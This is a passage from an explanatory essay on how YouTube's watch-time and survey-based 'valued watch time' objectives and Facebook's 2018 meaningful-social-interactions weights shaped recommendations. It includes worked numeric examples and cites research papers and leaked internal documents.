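Here Tᵢ is the watch time after click i, and Σ adds up over all the clicks. The sum is largest where its slope is zero, which happens when ΣTᵢ/p = (N − k)/(1 − p). Rearranging gives the odds that the model learns:

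p/(1 − p) = ΣTᵢ / (N − k)

That is the total number of minutes watched, divided by the number of impressions that got no click. YouTube wanted the total divided by *all* the impressions, ΣTᵢ/N, which is the expected watch time per impression. Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, show why the two are close. Dividing the top and bottom by N gives:

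odds = (expected watch time) / (1 − click rate)

YouTube's click rate is estimated at around 1%, so about 0.99 of showings don't lead to a click. Dividing by 0.99 raises the result by about 1%, which hardly matters for ranking. YouTube can therefore use the odds as an estimate of the minutes it will gain by showing a video.

Here is the calculation for two invented videos, one with footage of a match and one with a misleading thumbnail:

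| | Match footage | Misleading video |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 50 | 200 |
| Minutes watched per click | 6 | 0.5 |
| Click rate | 5% | 20% |
| Total minutes watched | 300 | 100 |
| Minutes per impression | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Odds the model learns | 300/950 = 0.316 | 100/800 = 0.125 |

The misleading video gets four times as many clicks as the match footage, but the footage gets three times as many minutes watched per impression. The learned odds also rank the footage first, although they overstate its minutes per impression by 5% and the misleading video's by 25%, because people click on these invented videos far more often than 1% of the time.

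The error always favours videos with high click rates, so it can change the ranking when two videos have similar total watch times. If viewers of the match footage stayed for only 2.2 minutes, its total watch time would be 110 minutes, against 100 for the misleading video, but its odds would be 110/950, or 0.116, and it would rank second. The approximation fails completely in apps where videos play automatically, as *CREAD* (2024) points out, because every video shown gets played, leaving no unclicked impressions to divide by.

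Clicks still matter under this method, because minutes per impression equal the click rate multiplied by the minutes watched per click. Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* (2017), which interpreted the YouTube paper for creators, concluded that a great thumbnail and title remained essential. A misleading thumbnail can still help a video rank well. The misleading video in the table gets four times as many clicks as the footage, so it would match the footage in minutes per impression if its viewers stayed for a minute and a half, a quarter as long. Ranking by watch time therefore demotes a deceptive video much more when viewers quickly leave than when they keep watching in the hope of seeing what was promised.

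The 2016 method is also narrower than the policy YouTube announced in 2012. YouTube had told creators it was optimising for how much a video added to the whole viewing session, including what the person watched next. Covington and colleagues describe training weights that count only the time spent on the clicked video. They also say YouTube kept adjusting the final objective using A/B tests, so it may have rewarded longer sessions in other ways.

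### What minutes get wrong

Watch time favours long videos, just as counting hours favoured series over films at Netflix. Zhan and colleagues, who worked at the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou, studied this effect there. In more than 20 billion records, people spent more time on longer videos. Over eleven months, the app increasingly showed longer videos, which the researchers attribute to the goal of maximising watch time. Part of the shift could have come from people uploading longer videos, and impression counts can't separate the two causes.

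Their explanation is plausible, though, because the bias can reinforce itself. Longer videos get more watch time, so the system shows them more often. They then make up more of the training examples, and YouTube's method also tends to give each click on them more weight. The model gets better at predicting how people watch long videos and can neglect short ones.

To correct this, Zhan and colleagues grouped videos by length. Their model predicts how a person's watch time will compare with other viewings in the same group, then converts that prediction into minutes. For example, it might predict that someone will watch a one-minute video for longer than 80% of its viewers do, and a ten-minute video for less time than most do. If those predictions convert to 55 seconds and three minutes, the longer video still ranks first.

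In a 24-hour live test, a version of this method raised watch time by 0.746% over a simpler model, compared with a typical improvement at Kuaishou of about 0.1%. It made no significant difference to likes, follows, shares or comments. The correction made the predictions more accurate, but long videos kept the advantage of having more minutes to watch. Researchers are still working on the problem, and *DADF* (2026) lists four methods that deal with video length in different ways and notes that watch time remains widely used.

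Ranking by the percentage watched would have the opposite bias, favouring short videos because they are easier to finish. In 2021, a viewer asked Goodrow whether watching half of a five-minute video was better or worse than watching three minutes of a ten-minute one. The first ranks higher by percentage, but the second ranks higher by minutes. Goodrow replied that it depended on which video the person was likely to find more satisfying, Tubefilter (2021) reported. That seems right, but YouTube can't determine which video that is from either number.

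Creators responded to the new measure within months. In its 2012 post, YouTube said that some had lengthened their videos to collect more watch time, while others had shortened theirs to get viewers to finish. It advised against both, and warned that a longer video can lose viewers, as a comedy sketch can when it drags on. The warning is fair, but it applies only to padding that makes viewers leave. If a creator delays the answer to a question by three minutes and most people wait for it, the video gains watch time by wasting three minutes of those viewers' time.

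Advertising gave creators a separate reason to make longer videos. YouTube could insert more advertisements into a video that people watched for longer, and creators shared the income, so a creator might add five minutes without thinking about recommendations. A general increase in video length therefore can't show how much the ranking system contributed. Many videos just over the minimum length for an extra advertisement would suggest that creators were responding to the advertising rules. If creators who carried no advertisements also made longer videos, the ranking system would be a more likely cause.

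Critics inside and outside YouTube made a more serious charge, that watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos, as Fortune reported in 2019. The method allows this, because an hour of conspiracy theory counts the same as an hour of history. The essay on Doerr's book collects accounts from young people who say that YouTube's suggestions led them towards the far right. These accounts show that this could happen, but not how often it did. Goodrow disputes that such material is especially engaging, and cites a YouTube test in which demoting tabloid-style videos slightly increased watch time.

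The switch to watch time addressed the problem that prompted it. Tandon reports that most videos with misleading titles and thumbnails began to disappear, as one would expect, since people usually leave when a video isn't what they were promised and a quick exit now counted against it. Watch time is a good test of whether a thumbnail was honest but a much weaker test of whether the video was worth watching, because people also stay for things they later wish they had skipped. Covington and colleagues acknowledged this gap in their 2016 paper, writing that "we rarely observe the ground truth of user satisfaction".

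In 2021, Goodrow gave the example of staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. The system would have counted that evening as a success because he clicked and kept watching. Clicks and watch time could not show that he regretted it, so YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos in order to measure "valued watch time" separately.

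## How did YouTube bring viewer surveys into its recommendations?

Jim McFadden, a software engineer on YouTube's recommendations, had watched a commencement speech by the writer David Foster Wallace and thought it was really good. YouTube's records could show that he had watched it and for how long, but "there's nothing really in our data about how much I like this", he said in an interview that Arab News carried in late 2017. Half-watching sports highlights for the same number of minutes would have left much the same record. McFadden also worried that too many people felt their nightly hours of highlights, comedy clips and make-up tutorials were a waste.

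Watch time undervalued the speech in his example and overvalued the random videos of Goodrow's late nights. Predicting watch time more accurately would have fixed neither error. Both errors affected more viewing as the share of YouTube's watch time driven by recommendations rose from 40% in early 2014 to 70% by late 2017.

### The 2017 survey

In January 2017, YouTube began using survey answers to decide what to recommend. It was surveying nearly 10% of its users, which would be about 150 million of its 1.5 billion. In one version of the survey, YouTube picked a video the person had watched in the past week and asked whether it was "one of the best", "great", "about average", "poor" or "one of the worst". YouTube used the answers to predict which videos other people would rank among the best they had watched recently, and promoted those.

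At the same time, YouTube gave less weight to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because people press them for different reasons. Netflix replaced its stars with thumbs three months later. Netflix wanted more ratings than it was getting with stars, while YouTube had found a way to survey people who never press either button, so the two decisions conflict less than they seem to.

Asking viewers about the past week has an advantage over asking them the moment a video ends, because some of the excitement has worn off. But viewers judge "one of the best" against whatever else they have been watching, so they could say it of a dull video if the others that week were duller.

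### Valued watch time

By 2021, YouTube was describing a survey in which viewers rated videos from one to five stars. YouTube asked viewers why they had given a video one or two stars, or four or five, and the possible reasons for a high rating included "inspirational" and "meaningful". YouTube counts time spent on a video as valued watch time only if the viewer gives the video four or five stars. When there is no survey answer for a viewing, a model predicts one.

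Suppose two people each watch a ten-minute video to the end. One video is a bicycle repair tutorial and the other is a compilation of pranks. The probabilities here are invented:

| | Repair tutorial | Prank compilation |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes watched | 10 | 10 |
| Predicted chance of four or five stars | 80% | 40% |
| Expected valued minutes | 8 | 4 |

The tutorial and the compilation have the same watch time, but the tutorial has twice as much valued watch time. This is only the simplest way to combine the two numbers. YouTube has not published its real formula, and it says the system "doesn't follow a set formula" because the importance of each signal varies from person to person. For example, if someone shares every video they watch, including the ones they rate one star, their shares count for little.

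Valued watch time should help with Goodrow's late nights if he would have given those videos three stars or fewer. It helps less with McFadden's speech because five stars count the same as four. A minute of one of the best videos a person has seen all year counts no more than a minute of one they merely liked.

Valued watch time also favours long videos, as watch time does. If 95% of viewers would give four or five stars to a two-minute video on unblocking a sink, it averages 1.9 valued minutes per viewer. A ten-minute version that only 60% would rate that highly averages 6, as long as people watch it to the end.

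YouTube checks the model by holding back some survey answers from training and comparing them with the model's predictions. This is a sound test for people who respond to surveys, but it can't show whether the model is right about people who ignore them, because YouTube has no answers from those people to compare.

### One model for engagement and satisfaction

A predicted survey answer is only one of many predictions that YouTube has to combine. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, describe how Google engineers did this for the list of suggestions beside a video. Their model scores a few hundred candidates and makes two groups of predictions about each. Engagement predictions cover clicks and time spent watching. Satisfaction predictions cover likes, dismissals and the ratings people leave. (Likes count as engagement elsewhere in this field, so "satisfaction"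 has a broader meaning here than survey answers.)

The model combines its predictions by "weighted multiplication", with weights that engineers tuned by hand. Multiplying a prediction by a constant would change every video's score by the same factor and leave the order alone, so the weights are presumably exponents. In that case, taking logarithms gives a familiar weighted sum:

log(score) = w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + … + wₖ log pₖ

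Multiplying the predictions penalises a video that scores low on any one of them. Suppose the prank compilation scores 0.8 for engagement and 0.2 for satisfaction, while the tutorial scores 0.5 for both. With equal weights, adding the scores gives both videos 1.0, but multiplying them gives the tutorial 0.25 and the compilation 0.16. A large enough weight on engagement would still put the compilation first, and the paper doesn't give the weights.

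Training one network to make all these predictions can cause trouble. In the usual design, every prediction draws on the same shared layer. That saves computation, but what helps to predict a click may be of little use for predicting a rating, and the two can pull the shared layer in different directions. Zhao and colleagues replaced part of it with several small networks called experts. Each prediction has its own gate, which decides how much to use each expert:

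input to a prediction = g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + gₙeₙ

Here the e's are the experts' outputs and the g's are the gate's weights, which add up to 1. The gate for clicks might give most of its weight to the first two experts, and the gate for ratings to the fourth. The gates learn these weights in training, along with the rest of the model. In YouTube's model, the satisfaction predictions tended to rely heavily on a few of the experts.

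The engineers compared the designs in live experiments. The engagement measure was time spent on recommended videos, and the satisfaction measure came from survey ratings:

| Model | Multiplications | Engagement | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared layer | 3.7 million | baseline | baseline |
| Larger shared layer | 6.1 million | +0.10% | +1.89% |
| Four experts | 3.7 million | +0.20% | +1.22% |
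| Eight experts | 6.1 million | +0.45% | +3.07% |

Making the old design bigger could have produced more than half of the 3.07% gain in satisfaction. The experts added the rest without reducing viewing time. So at this stage YouTube didn't have to choose between satisfaction and viewing time, because a better model could raise both.

The other main change dealt with screen position. People click more on videos near the top of a list, partly because of their position. A model trained on those clicks will rate these videos too highly and put them at the top again. This is a version of the feedback loop that Gomez-Uribe and Hunt described at Netflix.

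To keep a video's position from biasing its recommendations, Zhao and colleagues added a small side network that takes only the position and the type of device as input. During training, its output is added to the main network's, so the side network can account for the effect of position on clicks. When the system ranks new videos, it treats position as missing and relies on the main network. This raised engagement by 0.24%, whereas giving the main network the position as another input lowered engagement by 0.07%.

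### Predicting the missing answers

*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2021) explains in more detail how a company can train a recommender on surveys that hardly anyone answers. The paper, by Google researchers, identifies the platform only as a large commercial one, but later work on YouTube's ranking uses a similar satisfaction metric.

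The researchers began with more than two million viewings with survey ratings. People who gave higher ratings had typically finished more of the item. But the proportion watched varied widely within each rating, and people who had watched the same proportion often gave very different ratings. Which item someone watched predicted their rating better than how long they spent on it, which is fairly direct evidence for McFadden's complaint.

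Only about 2% of people responded to a survey, and only one in several thousand recorded interactions came with a rating. The researchers therefore trained a network to estimate the chance that a person would give an item four or five stars. Most of the answers were favourable, possibly because people prefer to answer questions about things they loved, so a model could do well by predicting that everyone is satisfied with everything. To prevent this, the researchers gave each unfavourable answer three to five times the weight in training, then adjusted the predictions to match the real mix of answers.

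They used the result to train a candidate generator, the part of a recommender that picks a shortlist for the ranking model. It learned by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. The old reward was engagement alone. The new one was:

reward = engagement × predicted chance of satisfaction

Multiplying in this way reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. A stricter rule, which set the reward to zero if the predicted chance was below 75%, did both. Under that rule, the repair tutorial would still earn 8 points for its ten minutes, but the prank compilation would earn nothing instead of 4.

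The A/B test ran for more than a month:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Satisfied engagement | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement | −0.93% |
| Five-star survey answers | +0.48% |
| One- and two-star survey answers | −1.89% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals | −3.03% |

The top two rows depend on another model's predictions of survey answers. That model was separate from the one used in the reward, but a system trained to score well on one satisfaction predictor might also score well on a similar one. The remaining rows are better evidence because they count things people did or said. Likes rose, while dislikes and dismissals fell, and none of the three were used to train the satisfaction predictor. The effects are small, though the experiment changed only one of several candidate generators.

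### Is viewing time still the goal?

When YouTube's survey system became public in 2017, Arab News reported that the company's "chief goal" was still to maximise viewing time. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, similarly argued in a 2022 study that YouTube continued to put engagement ahead of people's well-being, and cited the paper by Zhao and colleagues as a description of the trade-off. That paper shows that YouTube balanced engagement against satisfaction, but it doesn't give the weights, so it can't show which took priority.

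Google's later papers give a partial answer. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes how YouTube replaced its hand-designed formula with a small neural network, first for the recommendations beside videos and then on the homepage and in Shorts, its short-video feed. The network's main objective is a measure of user satisfaction like the one in the experiment above.

The method assumes that a person looks down the list one video at a time. At each video they click, leave the list or move on to the next. The best order ranks videos by this score:

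score = [P(click) / (P(click) + P(leave))] × lift

The chance of moving on drops out of the calculation, because a person who moves on reaches the next video. Lift is the satisfaction YouTube expects from the person after they click, minus the satisfaction it expects if they leave. YouTube still expects some satisfaction if they leave, since they may find something through search or come back later.

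For example, a video with a 10% chance of a click, a 2% chance of making the person leave, and a lift of 3 scores 0.10/0.12 × 3 = 2.5. A video with a 10% chance of each outcome and a lift of 4 scores 0.10/0.20 × 4 = 2, so it ranks lower even though it is the better one to watch.

The engineers tested ignoring the value of leaving. Satisfaction credited to the suggestions beside videos rose by 0.2%, so a team judged only on that part of the site would have launched the change. But total satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%. The suggestions had apparently been credited with viewing that would have happened anyway.

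By 2024 YouTube no longer ranked videos simply for viewing time. But its satisfaction measure combines predicted survey answers with engagement, so more viewing still raises it if YouTube expects the viewer to approve. Calling this satisfaction "long-term" is generous, because the network trains on what users did over the past few days and so cannot learn what they would think a month later.

YouTube was still using valued watch time in 2026. *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports it as a measure in A/B tests on notifications, the homepage and the suggestions beside videos, with tens of millions of users in each group. The tested changes helped the system learn how actions such as saving and sharing a video are related. One change cut the number of notifications by 7.21%, yet valued watch time rose by 0.19% and fewer people opted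 out of notifications. A similar change on the homepage raised valued watch time by 0.05%, with a margin of error of about 0.04 percentage points.

YouTube could hardly detect an effect that small from raw survey answers. By the rule of thumb given earlier, detecting a shift of one hundredth of a standard deviation takes 160,000 completed surveys per group. At a 2% response rate, YouTube would have to send 8 million surveys per group. Predicting an answer for every viewing avoids this problem, and is how YouTube can measure such small gains if it still calculates valued watch time as it did in 2021. But any mistake in the predictions carries over into the experiments. If the predicted answers for a genre are too high, recommending more of that genre will look like an improvement. Zhang and colleagues withhold the exact definitions of their measures, so outsiders can't check for this.

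### Satisfied viewers of false videos

Surveys can also lead the system to recommend false videos, and better predictions would not fix this. Someone who believes that the moon landing was a hoax may sincerely call a video about it one of the best of the week. YouTube's executives acknowledged in 2017 that such an answer would lead the system to recommend the video more widely. Goodrow said they would love the satisfaction measure to push such videos down, but "people will report satisfaction on quite a variety of things". Guillaume Chaslot, who had left YouTube's recommendation team in 2013, raised the same objection: "Users are not asking YouTube to optimize for truth".

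YouTube responded by judging quality separately. It had been keeping racy and violent videos out of recommendations since 2011 and demoting sensational tabloid material since 2015. In 2019, it began to demote what it calls borderline content, which comes close to breaking its rules but does not break them. YouTube's examples include videos claiming that orange juice can cure cancer.

Human evaluators in many countries assess whether a video is inaccurate or deceptive, intolerant, or potentially harmful, and doctors advise them on health. YouTube trains a model to imitate their judgments and applies it to the whole site. For news and information, evaluators also rate how authoritative a video is, based on the speaker's expertise and reputation, and YouTube promotes the videos that score well. By January 2022, YouTube said on its help page that it would not proactively recommend a borderline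 video to anyone who didn't subscribe to the channel.

YouTube reports that the 2019 change led to a 70% drop in the time US viewers spent watching borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. The figure excludes viewing that began with a subscription, a search or a link. In 2021, the company said that borderline videos watched through its recommendations made up well below 1% of viewing, apparently across the whole site, and set a target of less than 0.5% of all views. These figures depend on which videos YouTube classes as borderline.

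Goodrow also argues that such videos don't do especially well by YouTube's ordinary measures. Flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than videos that say the Earth is round, and surveys show that borderline content satisfies only a very small portion of viewers. But these averages don't remove the need for demotion, because a personalised recommender chooses videos for each viewer, and it would predict that people who believe in a flat Earth would give a flat-earth video five stars.

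When YouTube demotes videos, it sometimes overrules what viewers say they value. That seems justified for a false cancer cure, because a viewer can love the video and still be badly harmed by it. It is harder to justify where informed people disagree. YouTube itself says that misinformation "often lacks a clear consensus", and gives this as one reason for demoting such videos rather than removing them.

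### What the feedback buttons do

Besides answering the questions YouTube chooses for its surveys, viewers can volunteer an opinion by disliking a video, deleting it from their history, or pressing "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel". If YouTube takes explicit feedback seriously, these actions should change what it recommends to them.

Mozilla tested YouTube's feedback controls with 22,722 volunteers, who shared data on more than 567 million recommended videos. Participants installed a browser extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on each video. Pressing it secretly triggered one of YouTube's controls, chosen at random. Mozilla reported that "Don't recommend channel" had a stronger effect than a dislike, but that neither fully prevented unwanted recommendations. Some participants said they had watched videos they didn't want more of, including guilty pleasures and clickbait.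 Mozilla asked YouTube to prioritise feedback over watch time.

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, ran a more controlled test in August 2022 using 140 automated accounts. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics, such as the American political left or the alt-right, for up to half an hour each. That raised the topic's share of the top ten homepage recommendations from between 2% and 11% to between 20% and 37%. The account then repeated one method of getting rid of the topic 40 times:

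| Method | Average change in the topic's share of the homepage |
|---|---|
| "Not interested" | −88% |
| Delete from watch history | −77% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | −49% |
| Dislike videos already watched | −45% |
| Watch politically neutral news | −38% |
| Dislike recommended videos | −30% |
| Do nothing | +32% |

The exact percentages are uncertain because the study used only five accounts to test each method on each topic. But clicking "Not interested" significantly reduced recommendations on all four topics, and the weaker results for dislikes fit YouTube's decision in 2017 to rely less on thumbs.

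In Mozilla's study, "Don't recommend channel" was the most effective of the controls, though Mozilla concluded that none of them seemed to have a major effect. Liu and colleagues found it much less effective than "Not interested". Mozilla measured whether later recommendations resembled the rejected video, whereas Liu and colleagues counted videos on the whole topic. In their test, the channel button almost completely removed the channels it was used on, but other channels on the same topic replaced them.

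None of the methods significantly changed the suggestions beside a video. This may be partly because Liu and colleagues always checked those suggestions while playing the same video on the unwanted topic. Zhang and colleagues confirm that the current video is the main signal for those suggestions, so someone who opens a political video will probably see more politics beside it, whichever buttons they have pressed before.

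YouTube's 2022 help page describes "Not interested" as a way to say that a video or channel wasn't what you wanted "at that time". That is much weaker than a block, and the homepage button did well by that standard. However, Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube, and estimated that 44% of such users had never heard of the button. About 94% knew about the dislike button, which had done much less to clear the homepage.

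## What did Facebook's 2018 meaningful-interactions formula reward?

YouTube addressed the limits of watch time by asking viewers what they thought of its videos. Facebook also decided that time spent was a poor goal, and in January 2018 it began ranking the News Feed, the main list of posts people see when they open the app, to increase meaningful social interactions (MSI) instead. The MSI metric gave points for likes, reactions, comments and reshares (passing a post on to one's own friends), and more points when the people involved were close.

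Most of what outsiders know about the formula comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed to US regulators and Congress in 2021. Many are posts that employees wrote for each other on Workplace, the company's internal network. Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* warned that reporters, including its own, had been naive about the role of these posts. A post may be one employee's argument rather than a company decision, so the source of each number matters.

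### Why Facebook changed its goal

During 2017, Facebook users commented, liked and reshared less and less while watching more video. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Hagey and Horwitz, reports that original posts had been declining for years. Nothing Facebook tried had stopped these declines, and some employees feared that people would eventually leave Facebook. Its teams studied the problem but "never really figured out why metrics declined", as a data scientist wrote in 2020. Their best guess was that video and other professional content was part of the cause.

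Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, gave the public a different reason. He argued that interacting with friends and family is better for people than passively watching videos or reading articles. On January 11, 2018, he announced that product teams would change their goal from helping people find relevant content to encouraging "more meaningful social interactions", according to Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed 'More Meaningful'* (2018).

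Mosseri (2018), who ran the News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher up. Examples included a request for advice or a news article that had started a debate. Because the feed has limited space, people would see less from publishers and businesses.

The two reasons are compatible. An internal training video gave both, telling employees that they had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. Zuckerberg also told investors that people are more willing to see ads around something they care about than around a viral video. The reasons conflict only when an interaction leaves people worse off, as when someone spends an evening arguing with a cousin about vaccines, which gives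 Facebook more comments, and goes to bed upset.

Zuckerberg warned that the change would reduce the time people spent on Facebook. Three weeks later, Facebook (2018) told investors that time spent had fallen by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day. The new formula did not cause this fall, which came in the last quarter of 2017, after Facebook had changed its video recommendations and begun showing fewer viral videos. BBC's *Facebook users spending less time online* also noted that the fall preceded the News Feed announcement. If 50 million hours was 5% of the total, people were spending about a billion hours a day on Facebook, or 43 minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. The average user had therefore cut back by about two minutes a day.

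Accounts differ on whether time spent rose or fell after the launch. Hagey and Horwitz report that it fell, as Facebook had predicted. Metz's CNN Business article, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, cites an internal note from November 2019, according to which MSI increased the time people spent looking at their News Feeds in 2018. Both could be true if people spent more time in the feed and less time watching video elsewhere in the app.

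### The evidence on active and passive use

Two Facebook researchers had set out the scientific case a month before the announcement. Ginsberg and Burke (2017), in *Hard Questions*, distinguished passive use, such as scrolling through posts, from active use, such as messaging friends and commenting on what they share. They cited four main findings:

| Study | Finding |
|---|---|
| University of Michigan | Students told at random to spend ten minutes reading Facebook ended the day in a worse mood than those told to post or to chat with friends there |
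| UC San Diego and Yale | People who clicked about four times as many links as average, or liked twice as many posts, reported worse mental health |
| Carnegie Mellon and Facebook | People who exchanged more messages, comments and Timeline posts said they felt better supported, less depressed and less lonely, especially when they talked with close friends |
| Cornell | Stressed students who scrolled through their own profiles for five minutes felt more self-affirmation than students who looked at a stranger's |

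Only the Michigan study randomly assigned people to active or passive use, and the result cited is their mood that same day. In the Carnegie Mellon study, people may have written to their friends more because their lives were improving. The Cornell students benefited from scrolling, which is passive, though they were looking at reminders of their friends. In the San Diego and Yale study, pressing "like" was associated with worse mental health, even though a like is a response to another person's post.

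These findings point to one-to-one contact with someone close, rather than interaction in general, as the most likely source of any benefit. Ginsberg and Burke write that broadcasting status updates wasn't enough. None of the four studies tested what happens when software selects posts because people will probably comment on them. Replying to such a post is quite different from writing to a friend because you were thinking of them.

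### What each interaction was worth

Facebook chose its new goal in November 2017 and wanted weights for the formula by the end of the year. Metz describes an internal note dated December 21 on how employees set them in a little over a month. The employees surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Many respondents placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

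The employees also looked at experiments in which some posts had received a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write after getting each kind of feedback. That is a sensible way to reverse a decline in posting, but it measures how well a comment encourages its recipient to post again, not how much anyone valued the comment.

The launch weights appear in several accounts. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the Washington Post's reporting, supplies the range for comments.

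| Interaction | Points in early 2018 | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | Metz; Hagey and Horwitz |
| Emoji reaction ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry") | 5 | Metz; Hagey and Horwitz |
| Reshare with no added text | 5 | Metz; Hagey and Horwitz |
| Text comment | 15 to 30, depending on length | *How Facebook Fills the Feed* |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 | Metz; Hagey and Horwitz |
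| Response to an event invitation | 15 | Metz |
| Response to an event invitation | 5 for a reply, 30 for an RSVP | Hagey and Horwitz |

Metz's figures come from the December note, which labels them the final weights for the first half of 2018. Hagey and Horwitz don't date the point system they describe, so the two accounts of event invitations may reflect different versions of the formula.

A comment counted as significant if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. "Congratulations to you both, wonderful news" and "You are a complete idiot" would both qualify, but "Congratulations!" would not. A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video.

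Facebook then multiplied the points by a number for the closeness of the two people. Metz gives 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. The metric is therefore a sum over all the interactions that took place:

MSI = Σ (points for the interaction × closeness of the two people)

A significant comment was worth 15 points between members of a group and 9 between strangers. Metz doesn't give the multiplier for friends, so the examples here use an assumed value of 1.

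On that assumption, the formula fits the survey poorly. Respondents told Facebook that who they interacted with mattered more than the type of interaction. But the points vary thirtyfold by type and only about threefold by closeness, so a stranger's long comment earns 9 points while a close friend's "love" reaction earns 5. A friend's like would outweigh a stranger's long comment only if the multiplier for strangers were below 1/30, or about 0.03.

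### How a well-liked post loses

Suppose one person posts a graduation photograph and another posts a complaint about a new cycle lane. All the likes, reactions and short comments come from friends. The numbers of interactions are invented, and short comments count for 15 points:

| Interaction | Graduation photograph | Cycle-lane complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Likes, at 1 point | 200 → 200 points | 30 → 30 points |
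| Emoji reactions, at 5 | 20 → 100 | 10 → 50 |
| Short comments, at 15 | 10 → 150 | 0 |
| Long comments from friends, at 30 | 0 | 15 → 450 |
| Long comments from strangers, at 9 | 0 | 25 → 225 |
| Total | 450 | 755 |

The photograph has more than six times as many likes, but the complaint scores much higher. Even if comments from strangers earned no points, the complaint would still score 530 to the photograph's 450.

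Facebook can use this total to check whether a new version of the feed produced more interaction than the old one. But it has to order each person's feed before they react, so it ranks posts using predictions. These depend on what and whom the person has recently followed, liked or engaged with, according to a Facebook explanation quoted by Search Engine Journal. One model predicts which posts the person will like, and another predicts which they will comment on. As in X's formula, Facebook multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds the results to get the post's score for that viewer.

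If the ranking weights match the metric's, two friends of both authors could see the posts in opposite orders. The probabilities below are invented too:

| Action | Frequent commenter: photograph | Frequent commenter: complaint | Quiet reader: photograph | Quiet reader: complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 40% | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| Emoji reaction | 10% | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Short comment | 4% | 2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
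| Long comment | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Score | 1.80 | 2.40 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

The frequent commenter sees the complaint first, while the quiet reader sees the photograph first. The commenter is eight times as likely to like the photograph as the complaint, but the 6% chance that they will write a long comment supplies three quarters of the complaint's score.

Facebook's real scores were much larger, averaging a few hundred according to the Washington Post investigation *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), so the company must have rescaled the sum or added other large terms. One such term was a boost for live video, with a weight that could reach 600. Another, "downstream MSI", raised a post in someone's feed if Facebook predicted that other people would comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. If the downstream term was large enough,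 the cycle-lane complaint could rank first even for the quiet reader, because Facebook predicted that other people would argue about it later.

In 2019, a Facebook data scientist found that the scores had no upper limit. A few posts reached a billion. Facebook could halve the score of a post it considered harmful, but half a billion would still put the post at the top of the feed.

### What effort reveals

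The weights rise with the effort an interaction takes. According to Merrill and Oremus, Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes one more step than tapping "like", so it suggests that the post made a stronger impression, and that writing a reply takes more effort still. This is a reasonable way to tell attention from inattention, since a video can keep playing after the viewer falls asleep, but writing a five-word comment requires attention.

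A long comment shows that a post mattered enough to answer, but the person may have hated it. Similarly, two friends may exchange six comments because they enjoy each other's company or because they are falling out. The launch formula took into account the length of a comment and how close the people were, but not what they wrote, so six long comments between friends earned 180 points whether the exchange was warm or bitter.

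An argument may even earn more points than an exchange of congratulations, which usually ends with a thank-you. People often reply to an insult with another insult, and each one adds 30 points.

The surveys behind the weights were unlikely to catch this. Jenna Burrell, director of research at the nonprofit Data & Society, pointed out to Metz that the December note doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. People who call friends' comments meaningful are probably imagining nice ones. A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz the company had done a "significant amount" of research and tried three versions on some users before launch.

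At least one employee warned early on that favouring "controversial" posts, including ones that made people angry, could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. A colleague answered, "It's possible." Mosseri's announcement did promise to keep demoting "engagement bait", meaning posts that goad people into commenting, but this did not necessarily cover posts that drew comments by starting a fight rather than by asking for them.

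Users had no reason to suspect that an angry reaction counted in a post's favour. Zuckerberg once told a user publicly that people could use it to show they disliked something. Anyone who did so raised the post's score five times as much as a like would have, and prompted Facebook to show them more posts like it.

### How Facebook changed the weights

Facebook cut the weight of emoji reactions in stages, which Merrill and Oremus trace through the leaked documents:

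| Date | "Angry" | "Love" and "sad" |
|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Metz dates the last step slightly later. An internal post of September 15 scheduled it for around October 1.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* fairly objected to the Post's headline about "five points for anger", because Facebook had given all five new emojis the same weight. According to a 2020 document, people pressed "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times, a ratio of about 26 to 1, so most of the points from these two reactions came from "love". But the overall ratio matters less for a post designed to make people angry, because most of its reactions may be angry.

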